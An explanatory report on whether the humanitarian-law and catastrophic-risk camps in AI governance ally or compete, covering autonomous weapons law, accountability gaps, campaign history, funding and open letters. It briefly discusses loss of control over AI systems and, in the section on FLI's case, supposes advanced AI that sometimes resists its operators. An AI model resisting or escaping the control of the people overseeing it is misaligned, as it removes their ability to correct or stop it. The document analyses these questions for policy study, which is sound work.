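# Humanitarian law and catastrophic risk in AI governance: do the two camps ally or compete?

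## The two framings, and what would count as alliance or crowding out

People who want governments to control artificial intelligence (AI) argue from two different kinds of harm. Those who use the humanitarian framing argue that weapons that pick their own targets in war will kill civilians, violate human dignity and leave nobody to answer for the deaths. They rely on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which limits how armies may fight and protects civilians. Those who use the catastrophic risk framing fear that people will lose the ability to stop one of the most capable AI systems, or that somebody will use one to kill on a very large scale, with human extinction as the worst case.

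The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, belongs to the humanitarian camp. So does Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 civil society organisations, according to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose founders wanted to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, belongs to the catastrophic risk camp. But FLI also campaigns against some autonomous weapons, so not every organisation fits into only one camp.

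Whether the camps help each other matters to anyone with limited support to give, such as a foundation with one grant or a legislator with room for one bill. If the camps are allies, backing either advances both. If one camp's success uses up attention, money, agenda time or legal scope that the other needs, backing it does hidden damage to the other. If they work independently, the choice can rest on which harm seems worse or easier to prevent.

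### One automated strike

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force without further human intervention. The definition does not require AI, and it covers landmines and the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles.

Suppose an enemy moves its soldiers in requisitioned civilian trucks. A commander launches a drone that will circle over forty kilometres of road for six hours and dive at any vehicle whose shape and heat match a stored profile of those trucks. Two hours later, it destroys a matching truck that is carrying a family away from the fighting.

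The legal work should have begun long before the launch. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, must carry out a weapons review to check whether a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. The reviewers have to be able to predict what the drone will do. If its software keeps learning after launch, so that it may strike in ways its user did not foresee, the ICRC considers the drone likely to be indiscriminate by nature. The law forbids indiscriminate weapons everywhere.

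Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a truck is one only while it serves the enemy's military action, and it looks the same whether it carries soldiers or a family. People are even harder to classify. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands gains protection within seconds, but to a sensor the movement may look much like the start of an attack.

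Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander has to weigh the two without knowing whether the drone will find its truck on an empty road or beside a market. The rule on precautions in attack requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. If a piloted aircraft was available and would have let someone look first, this rule may have required the commander to use it.

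In the ICRC's view, the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so the commander must be satisfied in advance about every strike the drone could make, along the whole road and throughout the six hours. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins.

The Martens clause, which appears in the Geneva Conventions and other treaties, works differently from these rules. It protects people under "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers them. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* summarises a meeting on whether those principles could ever allow a machine to hold power over life and death. Humanitarian agencies objected that people would lose agency and dignity, and that moral responsibility would erode. These objections would apply even to a drone that never misidentified a target.

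The state remains responsible for violations by its forces. It is harder to hold an individual responsible for what happened to the family, because the law of war crimes applies mainly to people who intended the harm or knew of it. The commander meant to kill soldiers, and the programmer may have written the profile years earlier and never seen the road. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) describes this accountability gap as the difficulty of attributing criminal responsibility to people who had little or no control over the weapon. Human Rights Watch adds that victims would face legal obstacles if they sued programmers and developers under civil law.

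Bo was replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who thinks the gap is nothing new. A soldier who fires at a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime either. Heller thinks the machine's gap is a worry only if it is larger than the one armies already have, and expects machines to misidentify fewer targets. Bo accepts that the older gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can compare the two, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and, in practice, human and machine errors contribute to each other. Others say that the human decisions in design, programming and activation give courts enough basis for assigning responsibility, a position that the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* presents alongside the campaigners' warnings. When Bo wrote, no prosecutor had brought a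 war crimes case over an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, so both sides were predicting what courts would do.

The campaigners want meaningful human control, which means that people keep enough understanding of a system, and enough influence over it, to decide on its use of force and answer for it. Human Rights Watch says the operator must understand how the system works, the system must behave predictably and let the operator intervene, and there must be limits on where, for how long and against what it operates. The commander in the example could move towards that standard by cutting the operating time from six hours to twenty minutes, targeting tanks instead of trucks, and keeping someone at a screen who can abort the attack.

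### Extreme harm and loss of control

The catastrophic risk framing is based more on scenarios than on law. Loss of control, in its plainest sense, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, but published definitions vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as scenarios in which general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording because it limits the term to catastrophic cases. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower threshold, which is met when people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook*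 (2025) compared such definitions but did not arrive at a common one.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most of the literature on loss of control never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control comes in degrees, one group may have it while another has lost it, and people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence.

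How close the two camps look depends partly on how "loss of control" is defined. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the commander whose drone killed a family had lost some control, but by Bengio and colleagues' narrower one, nobody had, because the drone did what its makers built it to do and would have stopped after six hours. Yet the humanitarian camp uses the same words. ICRC (2021) warned of a "loss of human control and judgement" in the use of force and of "dangers of conflict escalation". The concern predates AI, as states agreed in 1907 that certain naval mines must become harmless once the user lost control of them. The phrase "loss of control" in a diplomat's speech is therefore weak evidence of which danger the diplomat means.

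Misuse is a separate fear that doesn't depend on a runaway system. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Rules about autonomous weapons would not address that risk, because the model doesn't select targets or fire weapons.

This camp does consider autonomous weapons as a means of mass killing. A post for FLI, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, aimed to persuade effective altruists (people who look for the most effective ways of doing good), some of whom doubted that the subject mattered. It put the future price of a small armed drone at $100. If half the drones fail and delivery doubles the total cost, each death costs $400. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, and the drones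 might fit in one shipping container.

The same post also argues that autonomous weapons could cause escalation. An army wants its weapons to be predictable to itself and unpredictable to the enemy, and when such weapons meet they may react too fast for anyone to intervene. The author took estimates of 0.5 to 20 per cent for the chance of nuclear war between major powers in the coming decades, with one to seven billion dead in the first year. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its value, expected deaths would rise by between 500,000 and about 150 million, far more than the number of soldiers robots could replace. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the tenth, which is an assumption.

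### Two uses of humanitarian law

Campaigners appeal to humanitarian law to argue for new rules, though not everyone who appeals to it wants them. UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reports that in 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly asked for a binding treaty by 2026, arguing that without one, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply. Human Rights Watch counted at least 129 countries in favour of negotiating such a treaty.

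The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. One of its experts stressed to Al-Monitor (2026) that it does not want to ban them all. Talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts the text. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions so that the draft would "not merely restate" existing law: a ban on weapons that the presence of a person can trigger, and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. The second would have outlawed the truck-hunting drone outright.

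Some states use the same rules to argue that no new ones are necessary. These states reason that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, whatever its technology, and that a proper weapons review already stops the unlawful ones, so governments need at most a clearer account of what the law requires. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, list such clarification as one of three options before the GGE, alongside a treaty and a political declaration. They confidentially interviewed officials from every UN regional group, and warn that a choice between treaty and no treaty misrepresents what many governments think. A government's position depends partly on which ministry writes it, because foreign ministries tend to put humanitarian concerns first while defence ministries tend to prioritise military usefulness.

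The argument from existing law has some force. The ICRC writes that rigorous reviews should already produce many of the limits it wants. But it answers that states read the law differently, and that the law does not settle every humanitarian and ethical question. A government's praise for humanitarian law is therefore ambiguous evidence that it is an ally, because it may invoke the law either to advance the campaigners' treaty or to resist it.

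### Three hypotheses and their signs

Alliance, the first possibility, can mean that the camps form a coalition around a shared demand, whether or not they share reasons, or that one camp's success makes the other's easier. The post for FLI predicts the second effect. It calls the governance of autonomous weapons a dry run for governing artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities), because it would give rival militaries practice in accepting common limits.

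Either framing could crowd out the other. Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. But talks about humanitarian law may leave too little room for escalation and other security questions. According to Blanchard and Goussac, most states see those questions as outside the GGE's remit.

The camps may also work separately, each with its own forums and funders, without helping or hurting each other. Blanchard and Goussac found something similar even within military affairs. Officials try to keep talks on autonomous weapons and talks on military AI from duplicating or contradicting each other, but few look for ways to make one strengthen the other.

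| Sign | Alliance | Crowding out | Separate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint events | Both camps organise and speak at the same meetings | One camp's speakers or topics displace the other's | Each camp holds its own meetings |
| Shared demands | Both ask for the same rule | One camp drops or opposes the other's demand | The demands concern different systems |
| Common signatories | The same people sign both kinds of letter | Signatories leave one cause for the other | Few names overlap |
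| Money | Funders add support for both | Funders move grants from one to the other | Budgets change independently |
| Agenda time | One session makes room for both subjects | One subject takes hours from the other | The subjects sit in different forums |
| Treaty wording | One text covers civilian harm and extreme risk | Wording for one excludes the other | Each has its own text |
| Votes | States back both and connect them in their explanations | States cite one as a reason to oppose the other | Votes on one do not predict votes on the other |
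| Public concern | Worry about one raises worry about the other | Worry about one lowers worry about the other | The two change independently |

A shared demand is the easiest of these signs to find and one of the easiest to overrate. The ICRC and FLI both want to prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people. The ICRC's legal case is that such a weapon cannot reliably tell who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, while FLI's post focuses on cheap mass killing. If engineers built a drone that recognised surrender perfectly, the ICRC's legal case would weaken, although its ethical objections would remain. FLI's case would grow stronger, because the post's author expects that weapons which discriminate well will tempt more people to use them. The two groups also differ on weapons that attack other weapons. The ICRC treats automatic missile defences as part of a comparatively restrained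 present practice, while FLI's post warns that very good missile defences could upset nuclear deterrence and that machines fighting machines could start a war by accident. A coalition that agrees on prohibiting autonomous weapons that attack people might therefore not agree on the next demand.

Unequal growth can also be mistaken for crowding out. Suppose funders give each camp $10 million, and a few years later give the catastrophic risk camp $50 million and the humanitarian camp the same $10 million as before. The humanitarian share has fallen from a half to a sixth, but the camp has lost nothing unless some of the new money would otherwise have gone to it. Showing crowding out therefore requires an estimate of what the smaller camp would have received if the larger one had not grown. This is easier to estimate for a fixed quantity, such as the days in a diplomatic meeting, than for donations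 or press coverage, where the total can expand. Both camps can also grow because of a common cause, such as a striking new AI product, without either having helped the other.

The *International AI Safety Report* shows how hard it can be to tell whether a single case is crowding out. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects and narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They present the change as a division of labour with other bodies, among them a new UN scientific panel on AI. Whether the dropped subjects have lost ground depends on whether that panel or another body takes them up, which readers can't tell from the 2026 edition's contents page.

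## Campaign records: cooperation, friction and money

Before AI, campaigners combined humanitarian and catastrophic-risk arguments against nuclear weapons. Humanitarian disarmament means seeking to ban or limit a weapon because of what it does to people, regardless of its effect on the balance of power between states. Campaigners in this tradition won the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide to messaging and partnerships from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, places the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in the same tradition.

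A large nuclear war could threaten humanity's survival, but the treaty's supporters talked mostly about people with burns and radiation sickness, and hospitals that could not treat them. The preamble covers both extreme risk and civilian harm. In it, states warned of "grave implications for human survival" and invoked distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, the same rules that bind a commander who launches an autonomous drone.

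FLI supported the treaty. According to its *Our history*, FLI mobilised 3,700 scientists in 100 countries, including 30 Nobel laureates, and presented a video at the UN during the proceedings. This self-reported account doesn't establish that the scientists changed any government's vote. Although 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The precedent fits AI only in part. A nuclear warhead can kill one city's civilians, and firing thousands can endanger everyone, so a ban on warheads serves both camps. An armed drone and a frontier AI model are different products, usually from different companies. Somebody worried about extinction therefore needs a further reason to see autonomous weapons as a common cause, namely that rules for drones would help with AI in general.

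### From open letters to a campaign

Roboticists and philosophers warned about autonomous weapons before the large humanitarian organisations. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and philosophers, proposed a norm against them in Berlin in 2010, according to Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics. The ICRC's president issued a statement on the subject in September 2011. In April 2012 Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, was the first non-governmental organisation to suggest an outright ban.

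According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2020 Campaigners Kit* (2020), Human Rights Watch, the robot arms control committee and five other organisations founded the coalition that October. They launched it publicly in London in April 2013, with a friendly-looking robot handing out bumper stickers in Parliament Square. Mines Action Canada, a co-founder that had earlier campaigned against landmines, managed the coalition's money for years.

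Members of the CCW took up autonomous weapons quickly, agreeing in November 2013 to discuss them and holding a first meeting of experts in May 2014, according to FLI's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). FLI held its launch event that same month, so the humanitarian camp had built a coalition and found a diplomatic forum before FLI existed.

FLI entered the debate in July 2015 with an open letter, which the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented at a conference in Buenos Aires. FLI's president, Max Tegmark (2015), wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI had helped organise the letter and that it had been signed by over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", a term the humanitarian campaigners already used. Their main reason,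 fear of a military AI arms race, came from arms control. Sauer (2016) observed in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* that autonomous weapons had drawn widespread media attention, particularly since the letter. The campaigners had gained publicity and the support of people who build AI.

Walsh organised another letter in August 2017, from founders and chief executives of nearly 100 robotics and AI companies in 26 countries. The signatories included Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. Walsh released the letter on the day formal UN talks were due to begin. Governments had postponed the talks because a few of them had not paid their fees.

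Conn's (2017) article for FLI, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, collected signatories' reasons for signing, and some combined the two camps' concerns. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that using AI in such weapons "hurts my sense of ethics", but he also expected a very dangerous escalation and feared for AI's good applications. Russell warned of new weapons of mass destruction in the form of vast swarms of small drones. Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, the first to sign, cited both harm to innocent people and global instability.

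FLI's short film *Slaughterbots* followed in November 2017. In one scene, as Gizmodo describes it, an unknown attacker's drones kill thousands of university students whom facial recognition has identified as having shared a video exposing corruption. The scene combines the humanitarian objection to machines reducing civilians to a profile with FLI's concern about killing on a large scale. Diplomats at the CCW in Geneva could watch the film that month, and FLI counts more than 100 million views across all channels. More than 10 million people watched a sequel in 2021. The view counts don't show what viewers concluded from the films.

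In 2018 FLI organised a pledge whose signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the making, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Fortune (2018) reported that 26 countries, including China, then endorsed a ban. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN and belongs to the humanitarian coalition Stop Killer Robots, announced that it had signed FLI's pledge alongside more than 230 organisations.

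FLI turned these separate projects into a standing campaign in August 2020, when it published a policy position and a series of blog posts. In 2024 it added a monthly newsletter and a database of autonomous weapons in production or on sale.

### FLI's case to effective altruists

Some people on FLI's side thought this work was a distraction. About three years after the first film, FLI responded in a post to sceptical effective altruists, with arguments about cheap mass killing, escalation and precedent. The argument from precedent mattered most for the alliance because it made the missing connection between drones and advanced AI.

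It begins by comparing two possible races, one between rival powers to build autonomous weapons and one between rival companies or states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both encourage secrecy and push safety aside, and in both the danger comes first from incompetent systems and later from competent ones. Stopping such a race would take agreement among rival militaries, and the author did not expect the necessary institutions to appear quickly or without earlier work to build on. Existing bodies that discuss AI, such as the OECD, tend to leave military matters out because that makes agreement easier, so they get no practice at the hardest part. Autonomous weapons looked like the easiest place to practise because the public and most AI researchers disliked them and few companies were lobbying for them.

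The author also found a technical similarity between autonomous weapons and advanced AI. If a commander orders a massacre, a weapon that cannot refuse removes an obstacle that a soldier's conscience might have presented. But the ability to refuse would also let the weapon disobey in other circumstances, which makes it harder to control. Designers of advanced AI face a similar choice between a system that always obeys and one that sometimes resists.

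In the post, the author called it "a deep moral error" to let machines decide to take a life, but added that such concerns were "not foremost" from the perspective of overall expected utility (good and bad outcomes weighted by their probability). FLI and the humanitarian campaigners could both sincerely condemn the same killing while differing greatly on how much it mattered.

Several readers rejected the link to AGI. One thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from science and engineering or commercial services, where a treaty about warfare would be the wrong tool. The author agreed that the weapons work would then be less relevant and argued for preparing for several possibilities. Another reader questioned whether the landmine treaty had taught people much about governing AGI. FLI's side thought the Biological Weapons Convention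 was a better comparison. The same reader argued that a ban would teach the wrong lesson, because the world would need practice in developing AGI safely and militaries could get some by developing safe weapons. The reply was that hardly anyone wanted to prohibit every autonomous system, so militaries could still get that practice by developing defensive and non-lethal ones.

One objection was that the humanitarian cause would crowd out work on catastrophic risk. A reader feared that a weapons treaty would use up the goodwill that countries and companies had for global rules on AI, and later explained that this meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. The worry was that AI companies would fight later rules if the first ones proved costly and pointless. Another reader worried that viral films and strong rhetoric would lose FLI the trust it would need when it later asked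 for laws on AI safety.

The author saw no reason to think goodwill was finite and expected one agreement to make others easier, but acknowledged that politicians sometimes have limited political capital. If forced to choose, the author considered a sensible treaty on powerful AI "clearly more important". Both sides relied on intuition. They disagreed about whether one agreement helps or hinders the next, but they argued over whether past treaties had been good for the world, and nobody traced the success or failure of a later agreement to an earlier one.

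The critics also attacked the estimates of harm. One noted that $100 drones could fly only about 100 metres. Even longer-range drones, moving at 20 kilometres an hour, would need half an hour to cross a radius of 10 kilometres, by which time noise and phone alerts would have sent people indoors. FLI's side answered that this assumed attack technology would improve little and every exposed place would have defences. It also cited the humanitarian camp's own research, on the Turkish Kargu drone, by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that sits on Stop Killer Robots' steering committee.

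On escalation, the same critic assumed mid-range figures: 4 billion deaths in a nuclear war and a 10 per cent chance of one. Raising that chance by a tenth, to 11 per cent, would add 40 million expected deaths, well below FLI's upper figure of about 150 million. The critic weighed this against the lives that might be saved by replacing soldiers with machines. If automation prevented a quarter of the 87,000 deaths a year in wars involving states, it would save about 650,000 people over three decades.

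The critic accepted that 40 million outweighs 650,000 but thought the increase of a tenth too pessimistic. On these numbers, though, autonomous weapons would cancel the saving if they raised the chance of nuclear war from 10 per cent to only about 10.02 per cent. The critic's better argument was that an incident with fewer dead soldiers might be less likely to escalate, in which case the weapons could lower the chance of war. The result depends on whether the weapons raise or lower that chance, which nobody in the exchange could measure.

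### The campaign's own reasons

Stop Killer Robots bases its argument on the wrong done to each person attacked. It uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for technology that reduces people "to stereotypes, labels, objects, or just a pattern of 1's and 0's". This argument holds even for a single victim, so the campaign doesn't need to show that drones could kill 100,000 people. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, its members also spoke about biased algorithms, human rights violations and gaps in legal accountability at UN consultations in May 2025.

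Bahçecik (2019), in *Civil Society Responds to the AWS*, traces the campaign against autonomous weapons from an epistemic community, a network of experts with shared knowledge of a subject, to an alliance with significant organisations such as Human Rights Watch. He finds that activists first presented the weapons as "killer robots" and that their framing shifted subtly as the coalition grew.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons argued early on that the weapons were indiscriminate, the same charge they had used to stigmatise landmines and cluster munitions. Rosert and Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that this objection would no longer apply once the weapons could tell civilians from combatants. They want campaigners to put human dignity first instead.

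Other scholars argue that the campaigners broadened their support by mixing different concerns, and made the public feel more insecure by linking the weapons to existing fears, but that neither necessarily brings a ban closer. If they are right, the scientists and frightening films that FLI contributed could have strengthened the movement without improving the chances of a treaty.

Stop Killer Robots has widened its aims, according to its own documents. In 2020 it said that its goal of a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons had not changed since its founding, and called meaningful human control "the positive way of framing this goal". In its *Annual Report 2024*, the campaign calls for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, and its mission has grown to include digital dehumanisation and automated harm. A year later its executive director, Nicole van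 Rooijen, announced that the campaign had extended its mandate to systems that suggest targets and support commanders' decisions.

Van Rooijen describes a "pipeline of harm" that starts when somebody collects personal data without informed consent and ends with a weapon. She wants to break down the separation between civilian and military AI. This could give her common ground with the catastrophic risk camp, though the civilian problems she has in mind are surveillance and the misuse of data. She and FLI are both concerned about autonomous weapons, but their wider concerns overlap less, because FLI sees these weapons as an early step towards AGI and she sees them as the end of a process that begins with personal data.

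They also define the scope of the subject differently. In a post to effective altruists, FLI set aside non-lethal weapons and AI that only helps people identify targets. Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research arm, objects to the word "lethal" because it confines scrutiny to armed conflict. The campaign also wants to stop autonomous killing by police and border guards. A treaty limited to lethal weapons in war might satisfy much of FLI's demand but leave out people the campaign set out to protect.

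### Shared meetings, from Freetown to New York

FLI's case is much closer to the campaign's when it addresses diplomats. The *Diplomat's Guide* gives five reasons for concern: the accountability gap, global instability, ethics, cyberattacks and unpredictability. It doesn't list AGI, but it does warn of extreme harm from "flash wars" that start by accident and from drones that armed groups could use for genocide. Like the humanitarian campaigners, FLI wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target people or escape meaningful human control, and regulates the rest. It also directs diplomats to Automated Decision Research for each government's position.

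In April 2024, FLI and Stop Killer Robots both worked at two intergovernmental conferences. At the first, in Freetown, which Stop Killer Robots had supported, West African states called for a binding treaty. The second, in Vienna, drew more than 1,000 participants and representatives of 144 states. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder and FLI board member, gave the opening keynote in Vienna, and Stop Killer Robots held its own civil society forum alongside the conference, with 180 people registered.

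In its account of Vienna, FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) welcomed frank discussion of genocide, weapons that target humans and the possible collapse of deterrence. The campaign's account focused on the chair's summary, in which states affirmed their commitment to new law. Neither group mentions the other in its account of the two conferences. Both were working for the same treaty in the same city, but these accounts give no evidence that they planned the work together.

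A more formal alliance formed in New York on 23 September 2026, when the governments of Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines cosponsored a forum with the UN Human Rights Office, the ICRC, The Elders and FLI. The Elders are former world leaders brought together by Nelson Mandela to work for peace and human rights. Their partnership with FLI began in 2024 with an open letter on nuclear weapons, pandemics, the climate crisis and ungoverned AI, so they already had ties to both camps. Stop Killer Robots did not cosponsor the forum.

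The forum's purpose was to persuade states to open treaty negotiations at the CCW's review conference that November. FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes speakers who relied on several kinds of argument:

| Speaker | Main argument |
|---|---|
| Beate Meinl-Reisinger, Austria's foreign minister | States have agreed on the elements of a treaty and should not waste that progress |
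| General Christopher Musa, Nigeria's defence minister | The weapons are spreading; rules must preserve human control and also protect states' security interests |
| Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief | Life-and-death decisions must never pass to machines |
| Eduardo Sanchez of Mexico's foreign ministry | People have a duty not to delegate matters of life and death to an algorithm |
| Anna Hehir of FLI | States have agreed on a draft by consensus, and the public wants binding rules |

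Nakamitsu and Sanchez made the ethical arguments in the humanitarian framing. Musa, a defence minister, spoke about both human control and military security. Meinl-Reisinger and Hehir talked mainly about procedure. None of the quoted speakers mentioned extinction, AGI or a general loss of control over AI.

FLI's own commentary between the quotations goes further. It moves from strikes on schools and the automated killing of civilians to fears that military AI could "accelerate terrorism, escalate conflict and enable genocide", and ends with the danger of systems "escaping meaningful human control". That phrase combines the humanitarian camp's standard with the idea of a runaway machine. FLI chose which remarks to publish, so the quotations are not a full record of the forum. But of all the sponsors, FLI had the most reason to quote a minister who talked about extreme risk from advanced AI,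 and it quoted none.

The forum is good evidence of a coalition, because an organisation from each camp publicly backed the same event and the same demand. However, most of the help came from FLI, which brought its staff and contacts to a cause that the ICRC had supported for years. Cosponsoring the forum did not mean that the ICRC endorsed any of FLI's demands about frontier models.

### Membership and money

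The public record doesn't establish that FLI has ever belonged to Stop Killer Robots or paid for its work. The campaign doesn't mention FLI in its annual reports for 2024 and 2025, and FLI doesn't mention joining in its published history. In those years, the nine organisations on the campaign's steering committee included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada, but not FLI. FLI could still have been an ordinary member, because the annual reports give the number of members without listing them all.

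Funding from FLI is harder to rule out. Most of the campaign's money in both years came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva, and the annual reports do not identify the original donors. The only other funder named in the 2024 report is United Peace International, a private Japanese donor. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 give a total for grants to charities but do not list the recipients. Nothing suggests that FLI sent money to the campaign through the Geneva foundation, but such a payment would not be identifiable in either set of accounts.

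The table compares the campaign's first independent accounts with four years of FLI's. FLI's figures for the years before 2024 come from its *2023 financial statement*, and those for 2024 come from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a summary of FLI's tax filings. FLI reports that grants made up 49 per cent of its spending in 2024, which works out at about $8.5 million.

| Organisation and period | Income | Spending | Grants to other organisations |
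|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2022 | $4.4 million | $379 million | $372.7 million |
| FLI, 2023 | $5.1 million | $16.3 million | $9.9 million |
| FLI, 2024 | $21.3 million | $17.4 million | About $8.5 million |
| FLI, 2025 | $45.4 million | $46.2 million | $26.7 million |
| Stop Killer Robots, August to December 2025 | 1.2 million Swiss francs | 0.48 million Swiss francs | Not stated separately |

FLI's income for 2025 was about thirty times the roughly $1.5 million the campaign received from August to December that year. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the causes. The campaign's accounts begin in August, when it started to operate independently of Mines Action Canada, and exclude what its 301 member organisations spend on their own staff and projects. FLI's accounts cover all its subjects, with no separate line for autonomous weapons. Still, FLI spent $17.6 million on its own programmes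 in 2025. If a tenth of that went on autonomous weapons, which is only a supposition, FLI would have spent more on the subject that year than the campaign's secretariat received in those five months.

The two organisations also get their money from different sources. In 2025 FLI received $45.2 million, over 99 per cent of its income, from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. FLI says on its *Finances* page that the programmer Vitalik Buterin is its largest donor by far and that it takes no money from governments or from companies seeking to build AGI. Nothing in the accounts suggests that any of this money might otherwise have gone to the campaign.

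Some money given for AI safety or catastrophic risk has reached work on weapons. FLI's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announces $7 million for 37 AI safety research teams, with funding from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, just above the letter on autonomous weapons. One grant funded research on keeping AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control", according to NBC News' *Elon Musk-backed Group Awards Millions in Grants to Keep Us Safe*. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $626,000 in general support between 2017 and 2020, under the heading of global catastrophic risks. FLI could spend general support on any of its work, which in those years included *Slaughterbots* and the pledge.

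In 2024 FLI gave the Federation of American Scientists, a group of security and technology experts, $1.5 million for an 18-month project on AI and global risk. *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) lists "autonomy and lethality" alongside nuclear deterrence, bioengineering and cybersecurity. The grant was more than six times the $232,280 that the humanitarian campaign Stop Killer Robots distributed to its members in two rounds of small grants from June 2024 to March 2025. Both FLI's grant and the small grants concerned autonomous weapons, but FLI's paid for research and policy advice, while the small grants paid for work such as lobbying members of parliament in Senegal, the Gambia, Togo and Nigeria.

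None of these accounts shows money moving from one cause to the other. Showing that would require the records of a donor who cut a grant to one camp to fund the other, or who turned the campaign away because FLI was already working on weapons. The campaign is worried about its funding, and its 2024 report made finding more donors and securing multi-year funding its priority for 2025. But when van Rooijen wrote about the pressures on humanitarian work and civil society, she blamed unprecedented military spending and did not mention AI safety.

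## Open letters and who signed them

The organisers of an open letter publish both a demand and a list of names, whereas donors can stay anonymous. The names are easy to overrate as evidence, because signing takes a minute and someone who cares about only one sentence has to endorse the whole text.

### The quarrel of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. In its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, FLI argued that society had paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects and could do so again. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* page lists 31,810 signatures for the letter.

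FLI had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, in support of its letter. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that it addressed none of the harms AI was already causing: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media were spreading, and power was passing to a few people.

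Gebru and colleagues also objected to FLI's talk of "powerful digital minds". They argued that people who think a chatbot has a mind trust its output too readily and blame it for harm its makers caused. This concern resembles the humanitarian campaigners' fear that nobody will answer for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. Gebru and colleagues wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model architectures. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers and the workers traumatised by filtering AI output. They agreed with FLI that synthetic media should be watermarked and that decisions about AI should not be left to unelected technology leaders. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

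FLI answered in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and weaponisation among its concerns, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. FLI therefore backed several of the critics' causes, but the critics were objecting to its priorities, and FLI had asked thousands of people to put a pause first.

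FLI also wrote that UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, had used the letter to urge governments to act faster on its AI ethics principles. Those principles oppose social scoring and mass surveillance, so a letter about uncontrollable AI may have helped efforts against present harms rather than crowding them out. This is FLI's own account, and it doesn't establish that any government moved faster.

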